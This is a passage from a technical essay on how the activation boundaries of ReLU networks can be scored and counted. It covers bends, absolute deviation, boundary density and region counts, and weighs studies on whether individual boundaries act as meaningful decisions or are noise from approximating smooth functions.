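5. Multiply the bend by the perpendicular distance from the boundary to the input on the far side, if no other boundary lies in between.

This takes only two gradient computations, which require little compute even in a large network. Scoring every boundary is much harder. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. In practice, people score the boundaries near particular inputs or along particular paths.

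### How far inputs go past the boundary

The fifth step matters because a bend is a change in slope, which affects the output only once the input moves past the boundary. From there until the next crossing, the network's output differs from the old affine function by exactly g·z(x). The size of this difference is the bend times the perpendicular distance from the boundary.

| Bend | Distance past the boundary | Departure from the old affine function |
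|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The second boundary bends the function one-fiftieth as much as the first, but has twice the effect on the inputs in the table. The third row describes a steep ramp, 1000 ReLU(x) − 1000 ReLU(x − 0.000001). Its boundary would rank first by bend alone, but the output rises by only 0.001 in total because the second neuron cancels the slope at x = 0.000001.

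The product is exact only up to the next boundary. If the neuron that switches there is in an earlier layer, ∇z may change, and if it is in a later layer, g may change. If it is in the same layer, it adds another term. Regions in a large network can be very small, so the formula may hold only over a short distance. In that case, one can accumulate the effect of many crossings, as absolute deviation does, or force the neuron on or off and recompute the output.

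The product also suggests setting the tolerance in units of output, because the right threshold on the bend depends on how far inputs go past the boundary. Suppose an output change below 0.05 is too small to matter. If inputs go up to 10 units past the boundary, we can ignore bends below 0.005. If they go only 0.1 units past it, we can ignore bends below 0.5.

For a classifier, that tolerance should depend on the gaps between class scores. Multiplying all the final layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every bend and every gap ten times larger but never changes the top-scoring class.

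### Rescaling a neuron

The size of the pre-activation is a poor substitute for this score because it can change while the network's function stays the same. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, then its pre-activation z and gradient ∇z are multiplied by λ and g is divided by λ. The bend g(∇z)ᵀ, the departure g·z and the network's function don't change. Grillo and Montúfar list this rescaling among the trivial symmetries of ReLU networks, along with reordering the neurons in a layer.

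For example, 3 ReLU(x − 1) and 0.03 ReLU(100x − 100) are the same function. At x = 1.1, the pre-activation is 0.1 in the first version and 10 in the second, so the neuron may seem more firmly on in the second. Yet both versions have a bend of 3 and an output of 0.3. A large pre-activation is therefore not evidence that a switch is important, and neither is a large g by itself.

Dividing z by |∇z| gives the perpendicular distance to the boundary, which does not depend on λ but does depend on the input's units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies distances by 100 and divides bends by 100, so neither number is very informative without its units. The departure g·z(x) is the same in both units, which is another reason to prefer it.

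### Other ways to score a boundary

A common way to compare two matrices is to take the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the Jacobians on the two sides of a boundary, this norm is |g||∇z|, the size of the bend. It can rank the boundaries of one network, but it has no upper limit, because a neuron's weights can be arbitrarily large, so a value of 5 is not large or small in itself. Dividing by the norm of the Jacobian on one side gives a relative score, but this works badly where the function is nearly flat on that side.

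David Holmes made a related suggestion in the comments on *On polytopes*, a blog post by Dmitry Vaintrob that is sceptical about studying individual regions. Holmes pointed to the theory of polyhedral currents, which records where a piecewise linear function fails to be linear and how much its derivative changes at each boundary. In this setting, that is essentially the information in Grillo and Montúfar's tropical weights. Unlike a list of boundary positions, it distinguishes boundaries where the derivative changes a lot from those where it changes little. Vaintrob replied that the density of regions is a proxy for the second derivative. That may be true of many boundaries taken together, but it does not help us measure the change at a single boundary.

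Another approach ignores the individual boundaries and compares the derivative f′ at two inputs. This also works for smooth activation functions, but changes in slope between the two inputs can cancel. For example, the ramp r(x), which rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval, has slope 0 at both x = −1 and x = 2, so the comparison gives zero even though the output has risen by 1. To isolate one boundary, the two inputs must be close enough to it that no other boundary lies between them. The difference in f′ is then the bend at that boundary.

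**Narrow layers.** In *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks*, Kim and Kim (2018) prove that, in a network with random weights whose layers grow at different rates, the largest bend outside the narrowest layer becomes negligible compared with the largest bend in it. Counting paths makes this plausible. Each neuron in a layer of 50 lies on 1/50 of the paths from input to output, while each neuron in a layer of 1,200 lies on 1/1,200, so switching a neuron in the narrower layer opens or closes many more paths.

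They tested the idea on networks with layers of 1,200, 600 and 300 neurons, followed by a last layer of 50, 100 or 150. With random weights and 50 neurons in the last layer, the average slope change rose steadily from 0.48 in the first layer to 1.29 in the last. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the difference between the scores for "9" and "4" along straight lines between images of the two digits. The average slope changes, from the first layer to the last, were 2.3, 2.0, 4.7 and 10.9. The last layer's was again the largest, but the first layer's was larger than the second's, the opposite of what their widths would predict.

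These results do not show that width is the cause in trained networks. The narrowest layer was always the last one, so its position could also explain the difference. Widening that layer also had no consistent effect. Its average was 10.9 with 50 neurons, 5.6 with 100 and 11.6 with 150.

Large individual bends also need not account for most of the total bending. In the trained network with 50 neurons in its last layer, that layer produced only about 7 percent of the crossings. Multiplying each layer's share of crossings by its average slope change gives the last layer about 24 percent of the total. The same calculation gives about 5 percent in the random network. Kim and Kim nevertheless suggest that one can ignore the other layers' boundaries if the last layer is narrow enough. They even approximate the network by a sum of constants, one for each last-layer neuron that is on, and report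 that this works well for image classification. This supports reading those neurons' states as informative. But a sum of constants jumps where the real network only bends, so the approximation's success must depend on how the data are spread around the boundaries.

Their measurements also leave out distance, so a sharp bend counts in full even if another neuron reverses it immediately. Because they measure the slope along a line between two images, a boundary that the line crosses at a shallow angle gets a low score even if its full bend is large.

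**Adding up bends over the whole function.** Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021), in *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, wanted a better measure of a function's complexity than its number of linear regions. They object that a count cannot tell small slope changes from large ones. It also penalises a network for having many tiny regions around its training points, even if it generalises well. For a piecewise linear function, their measure is

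HTV = the sum, over all pairs of neighbouring regions, of (bend) × (size of the shared face).

The face is a point in one dimension, a line segment in two and a surface in three. With one input, HTV is the sum of the absolute slope changes. On a disc of radius 1, max(−y, min(0, −x)) bends along three rays of length 1, by 1, 1 and √2, so its HTV is about 3.41. The two rays where neurons switch without changing the function add nothing. HTV also applies to smooth functions, where it integrates the size of the second derivatives, so it can be used to compare a ReLU network with other kinds of model.

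We could score a single boundary piece by its term in this sum, but weighting by the size of the face causes two problems. A long face in a part of the input space with no data counts as much as an equally long one through the middle of the data. Many faces also extend to infinity, so the total depends on where we cut off the domain.

In high dimensions, HTV also depends strongly on the choice of units. Aziznejad and colleagues show that replacing f(x) by f(αx) multiplies HTV by |α|²⁻ᵈ for d inputs. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so α = 2 multiplies HTV by 2⁻⁷⁸², even though the new function gives the same outputs when the pixel values are halved. HTV is useful for comparing functions on the same domain, which is how they use it.

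In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to taking the data distribution into account. They aim to explain why training tends to learn smooth functions first. They start from the same observation, that all the second-order structure of a ReLU network lies on its boundaries and its size is set by the size of the bends. They divide the data distribution into blocks of equal probability. Blocks are smaller where data are denser, so the description is most detailed where most inputs occur.

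For each block, they record the total bending, including its orientation, and a second total weighted by where in the block the bending occurs. The ramp from 0 to 1 shows why both are useful. Its two bends are equal and opposite, so if they fall in one block, the total bending is zero. The weighted total still reflects the pair's effect on the output, because it equals the size of one bend times the distance between the two boundaries, which is 1, the height of the rise.

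However, this score applies to a block, not to a single boundary. Zhang and colleagues note that different arrangements of boundaries can produce functions that are indistinguishable on the data, because the boundaries' effects offset one another. If two such arrangements get the same description, we cannot use it to identify which of their boundaries is important. That is reasonable for a theory of learning, but it does not settle whether a particular switch is a decision.

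### Inputs on both sides

On its own, the departure g·z(x) can greatly overstate a boundary's importance, even though we evaluate it at an actual input. For example, ReLU(x + 100) has a boundary at x = −100 with a bend of 1. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, each is at least 100 units past the boundary, so the departure from the old function is at least 100. But the neuron is on for every input, so it acts as a linear unit and its boundary doesn't separate any of the inputs.

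A better score asks how badly a single straight line would fit the function across the boundary. Suppose a neuron produces a bend of size B, inputs extend a distance a before the boundary and c beyond it, and no other neuron switches in this range. Along a line perpendicular to the boundary, the best straight-line approximation has a maximum error of

B·a·c / (2(a + c)).

The error is zero if either a or c is zero. If one is much smaller than the other, the error is roughly B times half the smaller distance. In the earlier example, a bend of 0.02 with inputs up to 10 units past the boundary produced a departure of 0.2. If inputs also extend 10 units before the boundary, the best line is off by at most 0.05. If they extend only 0.1 units before it, the error is about 0.001, so the line fits the function almost perfectly on both sides.

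This formula uses only the range of the data, so a single outlier can change the result. How often inputs fall on each side of the boundary also matters. Suppose half of all inputs lie 0.1 past a boundary with bend 1, while one input in a thousand lies 10 past a boundary with bend 0.02. Averaged over all inputs, the departures are 0.05 and 0.0002, so the first boundary has a far larger average effect, although the second has a larger effect on the inputs that cross it. The right comparison depends on the network's purpose. An average is suitable for predicting overall accuracy, but it would hide a boundary that matters only for a rare and dangerous kind of input.

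## What the number of boundaries between two inputs shows

If activation boundaries are decisions, a path between two inputs that a network treats differently should cross more of them than a path between two inputs that it treats alike. We can test this by counting crossings, without measuring how the function bends at each one. Counting also suits large networks, where a short path can cross thousands of boundaries, too many to inspect individually. But the count includes every crossing, whether or not it changes the function.

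### Two ways to count

Boundary density is the number of activation boundaries that a path crosses per unit of distance. The quickest estimate uses only the two ends of the path. It is the number of neurons that are on at one end and off at the other (the Hamming distance between the two activation patterns), divided by the straight-line distance between the inputs.

This estimate misses neurons that switch and then switch back. In the earlier network, where neuron C receives the outputs of A and B, consider the straight path from (0.25, 2) to (0.25, −2). C switches off at x₂ = 0.75, A switches on at 0.25, B switches off at −0.25, and C switches on again at −0.75. The path crosses four boundaries over a distance of 4, so the density is 1. Only A and B differ between the two ends, so the estimate is 0.5. The estimate counts the switches of A and B, which leave the output at 0 because C is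 off, and misses both of C's switches, which bend the function.

Even an exact count depends on how the network implements its function. The function f(x) = 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1) has one neuron and bends once. Suppose we replace that neuron with ten, each with an outgoing weight of 0.3, and space their thresholds evenly from 0.991 to 1.009. A path from 0 to 2 now crosses ten boundaries instead of one, but the output never differs from f by more than 0.0075. Because a wide network can spread a single bend over many neurons like this, comparing counts from networks of different widths is risky.

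### More boundaries between classes

In their work on the polytope lens, Black and colleagues use the number of boundaries between two inputs to predict how much the inputs differ in meaning. They expect the affine functions of two regions to differ more, on average, when more neurons differ between the regions' activation patterns. Neighbouring regions should therefore act alike. On this view, a single crossing matters little, and any decision has to come from many crossings together.

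Researchers have given two reasons to expect more boundaries between inputs of different classes. First, networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. A ReLU can suppress weak interference by keeping a neuron off, which requires boundaries between the overlapping features. Second, classifiers have to separate classes that no single affine function can separate, and each ReLU can help a little by folding the data.

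They tested the prediction on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They treated the activations at a hidden layer as the input and counted the neurons from there to the output whose on/off states differed between two images (the Hamming distance). They then divided this count by the distance between the two images' activations to get a density of boundaries. The density was higher for pairs of images from different classes than for pairs from the same class. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but it is small enough that their chart starts its axis at 80 percent of the average density. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output. They suggest this is because early layers represent lines and curves, which two pictures of dogs need not share, while later layers represent things like fur and faces.

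This measure of density, the Hamming distance divided by the distance between activations, should, if anything, hide the effect. The ratio tends to fall for pairs that are far apart, because the Hamming distance cannot exceed the number of neurons while the distance between activations can keep growing. Images of different classes usually produce more distant activations, yet the excess still appeared, so it is probably real.

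The extra boundaries may have nothing to do with class. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, had found a similar excess but explained it differently. They trained a network on MNIST digits until it classified every training image correctly, then counted boundary crossings along closed loops through the input space. Boundary density was roughly uniform on random loops. On loops through training images, it dropped sharply near each image and was higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. Novak and colleagues attribute this difference to distance from the data, because a blend of a 3 and an 8 looks less like a real digit than a blend of two 3s does. On this explanation, boundaries are dense where inputs are unlike the training data, whether or not the class changes.

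Some of Black and colleagues' own results fit that explanation. They moved gradually from one image's activations to another's and averaged the density over 200 paths. In the lower layers, density rose around the midpoint, which they take to mean that the path had left the range of typical activations. In one example, density was highest where the predicted class changed several times, but they call this trend "relatively weak". The later layers fit less well, because density there fell and flattened out along the path, even though those layers had the largest excess between classes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing paths between classes with paths within a class that stay equally close to real data.

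Black and colleagues also clustered activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, using only the Hamming distance between their on/off patterns. Many clusters had a recognisable meaning, such as different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The patterns therefore carry a lot of information about meaning, but this doesn't show that the individual switches do. A pattern confines an activation to a small region of space, as Black and colleagues point out, so inputs with similar patterns tend to have similar activations anyway. Clustering the activations directly also produced meaningful groups.

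### Class changes where boundaries are sparse

The polytope lens also predicts where along a path the network's answer should change. Black and colleagues scaled the hidden activation that an image produces, keeping its direction fixed, and expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense.

Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries around the origin in every direction they tried, including directions made of random noise. Density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation, then fell as they lengthened the activation, because boundaries that pass near the origin become closer to parallel to a path that leads away from it. Yet the predicted class changed many times far from the origin, where the path crossed few boundaries. They acknowledge that this was not quite what they had expected.

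Their explanation is that a large activation can move a long way even when the network's function hardly changes. The answer can then change without any neuron switching, as it did at x₁ = ¾ in the small yes/no network.

In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) measured how much a network's answer can vary within a single region. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched the image's activation region for the point the network rated most likely to belong to each of the ten classes. Because the class scores are affine within the region, standard optimisation methods make this search exact in practice.

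| Training method | Average number of classes in one region, higher learning rate | Average number, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Dropout | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activations during training, and dropout randomly disables neurons. In the plain network with the lower learning rate, a typical region contained inputs from almost every class, so a path could go from one digit to most of the others without crossing an activation boundary. Many of these inputs probably look nothing like real digits, since the search could move far from the original image. The two plain networks had almost the same test accuracy, 97.8 and 98.0 percent, so how the class boundaries line up with the activation regions seems to depend more on the details of training than on the task.

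### Random networks and rescaled activations

Every ReLU network has activation regions, even one with random weights that has learned nothing, so the existence of regions cannot be evidence that they organise what a network has learned. Hanin and Rolnick's finding that training has little effect on the number of regions strengthens this objection to the polytope lens.

The best reply is to compare trained networks with untrained ones. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the untrained network had neither the excess of boundaries between classes nor the dense shell, which suggests that training produced both. But in the scaling experiment, the untrained network's predicted class never changed, because activations from different inputs converged on the same output as they passed through the layers. Black and colleagues suspect that a quirk of their version of the model caused this, but they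 did not investigate. If the comparison between classes used the same network, the excess may have been missing partly because that network erases the differences between its inputs.

Another objection is that many language models normalise activations before each layer, rescaling them to a roughly standard length. If an activation's meaning depended on which region it was in, rescaling could change that meaning by moving the activation into a different region. Rescaling would preserve a feature stored as a direction, so normalisation should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

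Regions and directions are compatible. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in a ReLU network without biases, each region is a cone, and rescaling an activation never moves it out of its cone. Regions are then sets of directions. Black and colleagues present the lens as a modification of the view that features are directions, and they also found evidence for that view. The directions they extracted from a GPT-2 layer mostly had a single meaning, even though each direction passes through many regions. Each layer still applies a nonlinear function after the rescaling, so a full explanation has to include the switches. That is a reason to study nonlinearity, but it doesn't make the number of boundaries a good measure of it.

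### Comparing the count with the change in output

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether paths that cross more boundaries also show more nonlinear behaviour. Earlier experiments, including Novak and colleagues', checked activation patterns at evenly spaced points and could miss any region narrower than the gap between points. Gamba and colleagues wanted to find every crossing, so their algorithm steps from one boundary to the next:

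1. Start at an input x₀, facing in the direction d of the other input, x₁.
2. Pass both the input and d through the network, keeping every neuron in its current state. This gives each neuron's pre-activation z and the rate r at which z changes along the path.
3. For each neuron, compute −z/r, the distance at which it would switch.
4. Move forward by the smallest positive distance and update the activation pattern.
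5. Repeat until the pattern matches the pattern at x₁.

On the path from (0.25, 2) to (0.25, −2), neuron C starts with z = 1.25 and r = −1, so it would switch after 1.25 units. A would switch after 1.75 and B after 2.25, so the algorithm moves 1.25 units to x₂ = 0.75, where C switches off, and computes the distances again. Each step takes one pass through the network. To avoid rounding errors, the algorithm never takes a step shorter than about 10⁻⁶, so it can miss extremely small regions. Only about 2 percent of the regions it found were that small.

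They compared the count with absolute deviation, which measures how far the output departs from a straight line between its values at the two ends. For one output,

absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx along the path,

where a(x₀ + td) = f(x₀) + t(f(x₁) − f(x₀)) for t from 0 to 1, and d is the full step from x₀ to x₁. Both f and a are affine between crossings, so the integral is a sum of the areas of triangles and trapezoids, and the crossings from the algorithm give their exact edges. For a classifier, Gamba and colleagues compute one such number for each class score and take the length of the resulting vector.

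On the path above, the output is 1.25 at both ends, so a(x) is always 1.25. The output falls to 0, stays there while A and B switch, and rises again. The area between the output and a(x) is about 3.44. A shorter path from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.3) also crosses the two boundaries where A and B switch, but C is off throughout and the absolute deviation is 0. For f(x) = 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 2, the absolute deviation is 1.5. Replacing its neuron with the ten neurons described earlier multiplies the number of boundaries by ten but changes the deviation by less than 0.0001.

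Gamba and colleagues applied both measures to two convolutional image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in 10 classes, and also trained VGG8 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used 1,024 closed paths, each joining eight versions of a training image shifted around a circle with a radius of four pixels, so the paths stayed close to realistic images. An average path in VGG8 crossed roughly 78,000 boundaries.

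Across different paths in the same network, the rank correlation between the number of boundaries crossed and absolute deviation ranged from −0.15 for VGG8 with ordinary training to 0.27 for ResNet18 with random labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the paths in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The correlations were weak even though longer paths should tend to score higher on both measures. The number of boundaries crossed is therefore a poor guide to which of two paths has the more nonlinear output.

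Gamba and colleagues also compared the same paths in networks trained under conditions that should make the learned function more or less nonlinear. Fitting random labels requires a more irregular function than fitting correct ones. Data augmentation, which here means training the network on shifted and mirrored copies of its images, should make the function smoother. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 paths on which each measure was higher in the network expected to be more nonlinear.

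| More nonlinear condition | Less nonlinear condition | Network | Deviation higher | Count higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Correct labels | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| Random labels | Correct labels | ResNet18 | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation | Augmentation | VGG8 | 98% | 66% |
| No augmentation | Augmentation | ResNet18 | 100% | 3% |
| After training | Before training | VGG8 | 100% | 100% |
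| After training | Before training | ResNet18 | 100% | 79% |

The rows for random labels are the strongest evidence against treating the count as a number of decisions. With random labels, the count rose on every path in one architecture and fell on essentially every path in the other, VGG8, although both networks had to learn the same harder task. If each crossing were a decision, VGG8 would have needed fewer decisions to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels than to recognise real categories.

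Like the bend, absolute deviation grows when all the class scores are scaled up, even though no answer changes. The networks with noisy labels trained until they fitted every label, on a different schedule from the ordinary networks, so some of their extra deviation may come from larger scores. The count would still be unreliable, because its direction reversed between the two architectures.

The clearest result comes from ResNet18s of eight widths, which Gamba and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels corrupted. As the base width grew, the test error fell, then rose until the width reached 16, the interpolation threshold, where the network was just large enough to fit all its training labels. Beyond that width, the test error fell again. This pattern is known as double descent. Absolute deviation also peaked at a width of 16 and fell in the wider networks, but the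 number of crossings rose throughout.

So the widest networks had the most boundaries between inputs, but their outputs were less nonlinear than those of the network at the threshold. Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more similar as the network grows past the threshold. This can happen because a wider network can divide a bend of the same size among more neurons, as the ten-neuron version of f does.

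These paths never join two images of different classes, so the experiment doesn't directly test the excess crossings that Black and colleagues found between classes. But it undermines the inference that those extra crossings mark decisions. If the number of crossings barely predicts how nonlinear the output is, a few percent more crossings between two classes cannot show that the extra ones have much effect on the output.

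### How similar neighbouring regions are

Zhang and Wu compared nearby regions directly. They started from 1,000 MNIST test images and moved up to 0.2 units away from each in 100 random directions along which the class scores would stay constant as long as the input remained in its original region. In every new region they entered, they computed the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores, which is the direction in which that difference changes fastest. They compared it with the gradient at the original image by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

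The gradients were highly similar, though slightly less so in networks with batch normalisation. Near real images, a path can therefore cross many boundaries while the network applies almost the same weights to the input. This supports Black and colleagues' claim that the network behaves similarly in neighbouring regions, and it counts against treating each crossing as a discrete decision.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient, so it can stay the same even if the network becomes much more or less sensitive. Gradients also may not stay similar in deeper networks. Zhang and Wu cite earlier work in which gradients at nearby inputs became less alike with depth, until they resembled white noise. In such a network, a few crossings could change the gradient substantially.

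### Region counts and what a network has learned

Novak and colleagues compared 2,160 networks that all classified their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, and found that the number of crossings near the data did not generally predict how much worse a network did on new images. The number of crossings depended heavily on the number of neurons. The average size of the Jacobian, which measures how sensitive the network's class probabilities are to small changes in the input, was a much better predictor.

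The count tracked generalisation better in controlled comparisons. Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether the labels were random, whether training used augmentation, or which activation function the network had. In these pairs, the network with fewer crossings tended to generalise better. The count did not track generalisation when the pairs differed in batch size. Novak and colleagues counted crossings partly because summing the slope changes, which would have measured curvature, took too much computation.

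Two studies from 2026 count regions across a slice of the input space instead of along a path. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared networks with the same main architecture, some trained with labels and others self-supervised. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, for example by giving similar outputs to altered copies of the same image. On a two-dimensional slice through three MNIST images, a classifier trained with labels had 12,817 regions and 88.0 percent accuracy, while SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and 83.5 percent accuracy. The gap in regions was wider on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, where the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1 percent accuracy and SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 75.7 percent accuracy.

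Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that region counts can reliably indicate how good a network's internal representation is. Their results only partly support this. Two self-supervised methods, SimSiam and BYOL, had almost equal region counts on MNIST (3,653 and 3,730) but accuracies of 79.2 and 67.7 percent. MoCo had more than twice as many regions as either and the lowest accuracy of all, 66.4 percent.

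The count was more useful for detecting failure. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that normally stops it from giving every image the same representation. Within about 150 training steps, only around 5 percent of the original regions remained. The spread of the network's representations, a standard warning sign, did not begin to decline steadily until about step 400. A low count would be hard to interpret on its own, though, because they also regard a low count as efficient in a healthy self-supervised network.

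In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in networks that had too much to memorise. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to fit random labels on points in a square, and counted the regions exactly. Before training, each network had about 1,150 regions.

| Training points | Regions after 10,000 passes through the data |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 |
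| 500 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 68 |

With 10,000 points, the networks also failed to form useful class boundaries. The region count rose as the task grew, then fell far below its starting value, so a count of about 1,500 could come from a network with relatively little to memorise or from one beginning to fail. Changing the initial weights or the training algorithm raised the count for 5,000 points to 579 or 962, still below the starting value.

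### What a count can establish

Qi and colleagues note that the number of times a label alternates along a line sets a minimum for the number of affine pieces the network needs there. In a two-class classifier, the difference between the class scores is affine on each piece, so it can pass through zero at most once per piece. If the answer changes k times along a straight path, the path must therefore contain at least k pieces and cross at least k − 1 activation boundaries. For example, 20 changes require at least 19 crossings.

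This minimum falls as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, the scores are affine within each piece, so the highest-scoring class can change up to nine times there, and 20 changes of answer need only three pieces and two crossings. This is why Zhang and Wu could find almost every digit in a single region.

The minimum is also much smaller than the counts in real networks. VGG8's paths crossed tens of thousands of boundaries around a single image, far more than any plausible number of changes in its answer would require. Qi and colleagues prove an upper limit too: a straight path through three hidden layers of 32 neurons can have at most 33³ = 35,937 affine pieces. The number of crossings limits how complicated the output can be along a path. With no crossings the output is affine, and with few it cannot have many bends. With many crossings, the output may be complicated or almost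 straight.

Counts are therefore most useful for comparing paths of the same length in the same network. If boundaries are much denser in one part of that network's input space than in another, the denser part is worth examining more closely, for instance by measuring the deviation or adding up the bends. A high density may indicate a change of class, inputs unlike the training data, or many neurons that share a small bend, and the count alone can't distinguish between these.

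## Whether boundaries are a by-product of approximating a smooth function

A ReLU network can only approximate a smooth curve with straight pieces, and many different sets of pieces fit the curve about equally well. The position of any one boundary may therefore depend mostly on the network's random initial weights. Vaintrob argues this in *On polytopes*, where he calls activation regions, studied as rigid objects, "to leading order, a geometric form of noise". He accepts that large numbers of boundaries carry information, but he thinks this information is about curvature, a property of the function that doesn't depend on which neurons produce it.

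### Two drawings of a sine curve

Vaintrob imagines a drawing program that can only draw straight lines. To draw sin(x) between 0 and π, we can pick some points at random, compute the sine at each one and connect the results. Here are two such drawings with four breakpoints each.

| | Drawing 1 | Drawing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints | 0.5, 1.2, 1.5, 2.4 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.9, 2.7 |
| Slope change at each | −0.31, −0.43, −0.58, −0.55 | −0.28, −0.50, −0.77, −0.32 |
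| Total slope change | about −1.9 | about −1.9 |

Drawing 2 has its sharpest corner at x = 1.9, where Drawing 1 is straight. Nothing special happens to the sine curve there, so the corner comes only from the choice of points. The totals agree because the sine curve's slope falls from 1 to −1 over this range, and any reasonable drawing has to reproduce most of that fall.

If a piecewise-linear approximation to a smooth curve has breakpoints a short distance h apart, its slope changes by roughly f″·h at each one, where f″ is the curve's second derivative. A single slope change therefore depends on the approximation's spacing as well as on the curve. Averaging over many breakpoints recovers f″.

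Real networks behave somewhat like this. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues studied networks with one input and one hidden layer in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020). A neuron with incoming weight w and bias b has its breakpoint at −b/w. When the starting weights are Gaussian, the breakpoints cluster around zero, whatever function the network will learn. Training then moves them towards places where the target function curves, and this effect is stronger in deeper networks.

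The training examples also affect how breakpoints move. As one breakpoint moves, the loss follows a series of parabolas joined at the training inputs. Some of these inputs attract the breakpoint, some repel it, and it moves past others. Its final position therefore depends on where it started and which examples were in the training set.

### Many small switches in a wide network

The noise argument gets stronger as networks get wider. Take a network with n neurons,

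f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ aᵢ ReLU(x − bᵢ),

where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and the thresholds bᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The gradient at x is 1/√n times the sum of aᵢ over the neurons that are on, so each crossing changes the gradient by 1/√n. A path of length d within this range crosses about nd boundaries. A sum of k random signs typically has size √k, so over the whole path the gradient changes by about

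√(nd) · (1/√n) = √d.

The width cancels out. For the path from 0 to 1, this gives:

| Neurons | Boundaries crossed | Gradient change per crossing | Typical total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

All three networks are about equally far from linear. In the widest one, deleting any single neuron changes the output by at most 0.001 on this range, so no single switch accounts for the nonlinearity.

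Training can also produce a particular slope change without large individual switches. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons raises or lowers the slope by 0.01. If 5,050 raise it and 4,950 lower it, the slope rises by 1. This learned change comes from a surplus of 100 positive neurons, one percent of the total, but no particular 100 of the positive neurons make up that surplus.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, prove the limiting version for a similar network with Gaussian weights and thresholds. The gradient, plotted against the fraction of neurons that are on, is a random walk that converges to Brownian motion as the width grows. Brownian motion is continuous, so in the limit even the gradient has no jumps. It is also too jagged to have a well-defined slope anywhere, so a wide random network isn't smooth in the way a sine curve is. If a trained network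 approximates a smooth function, it learned to do so during training.

The derivation assumes that the neurons contribute similar amounts, which is reasonable at the start of training. Sahs and colleagues show that, under a common way of setting the initial weights, the squared slope changes add up to 4 on average at any width n, so a typical slope change is about 2/√n. But training could make a few neurons much more important than the rest, and the argument doesn't apply to those few.

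The gradient changes much faster with the input in deeper networks. Balduzzi and colleagues consider pairs of inputs that each activate half of the neurons in every layer, with a quarter active for both. With random weights, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers they pass through. It halves with each layer because the gradient is a sum over paths of active neurons, and each layer halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. Ten layers reduce the correlation to about 0.001. When Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the gradient of a 24-layer network at 256 evenly spaced inputs, it looked like white noise.

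In such a network, a short step can replace the gradient with an unrelated one. These networks have random weights and have learned nothing to base a decision on, even though such an abrupt change looks more like a decision. The change is also a problem for the curvature view, because if the slopes at neighbouring points are unrelated, the measured curvature depends on how far apart we place the points.

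Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve much more of the correlation. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, but their analysis covers only the initial weights. The argument from many small switches is therefore stronger for shallow networks, and for deep networks with skip connections, than for deep networks without them.

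### Density as a measure of curvature

A straight piece of length h differs from a curve by at most about |f″|h²/8, so keeping the error below ε limits the length of each piece to about √(8ε/|f″|). An efficient approximation therefore needs ten times as many boundaries where the curvature is a hundred times greater. Vaintrob compares this to 3D graphics, where programs save computation by using fewer cells on the flatter parts of a surface.

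In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a network on a function of two inputs that equals sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) when x₁ is negative and zero otherwise. The boundaries were much denser in the half where the function curves.

Inferring curvature from the number of boundaries is less reliable than inferring boundaries from curvature. Curvature is roughly the density of boundaries multiplied by their average signed bend, and counting boundaries gives only the density. Many boundaries with opposite bends can cancel out and leave the function almost straight, which is one possible explanation for the weak correlations that Gamba and colleagues found.

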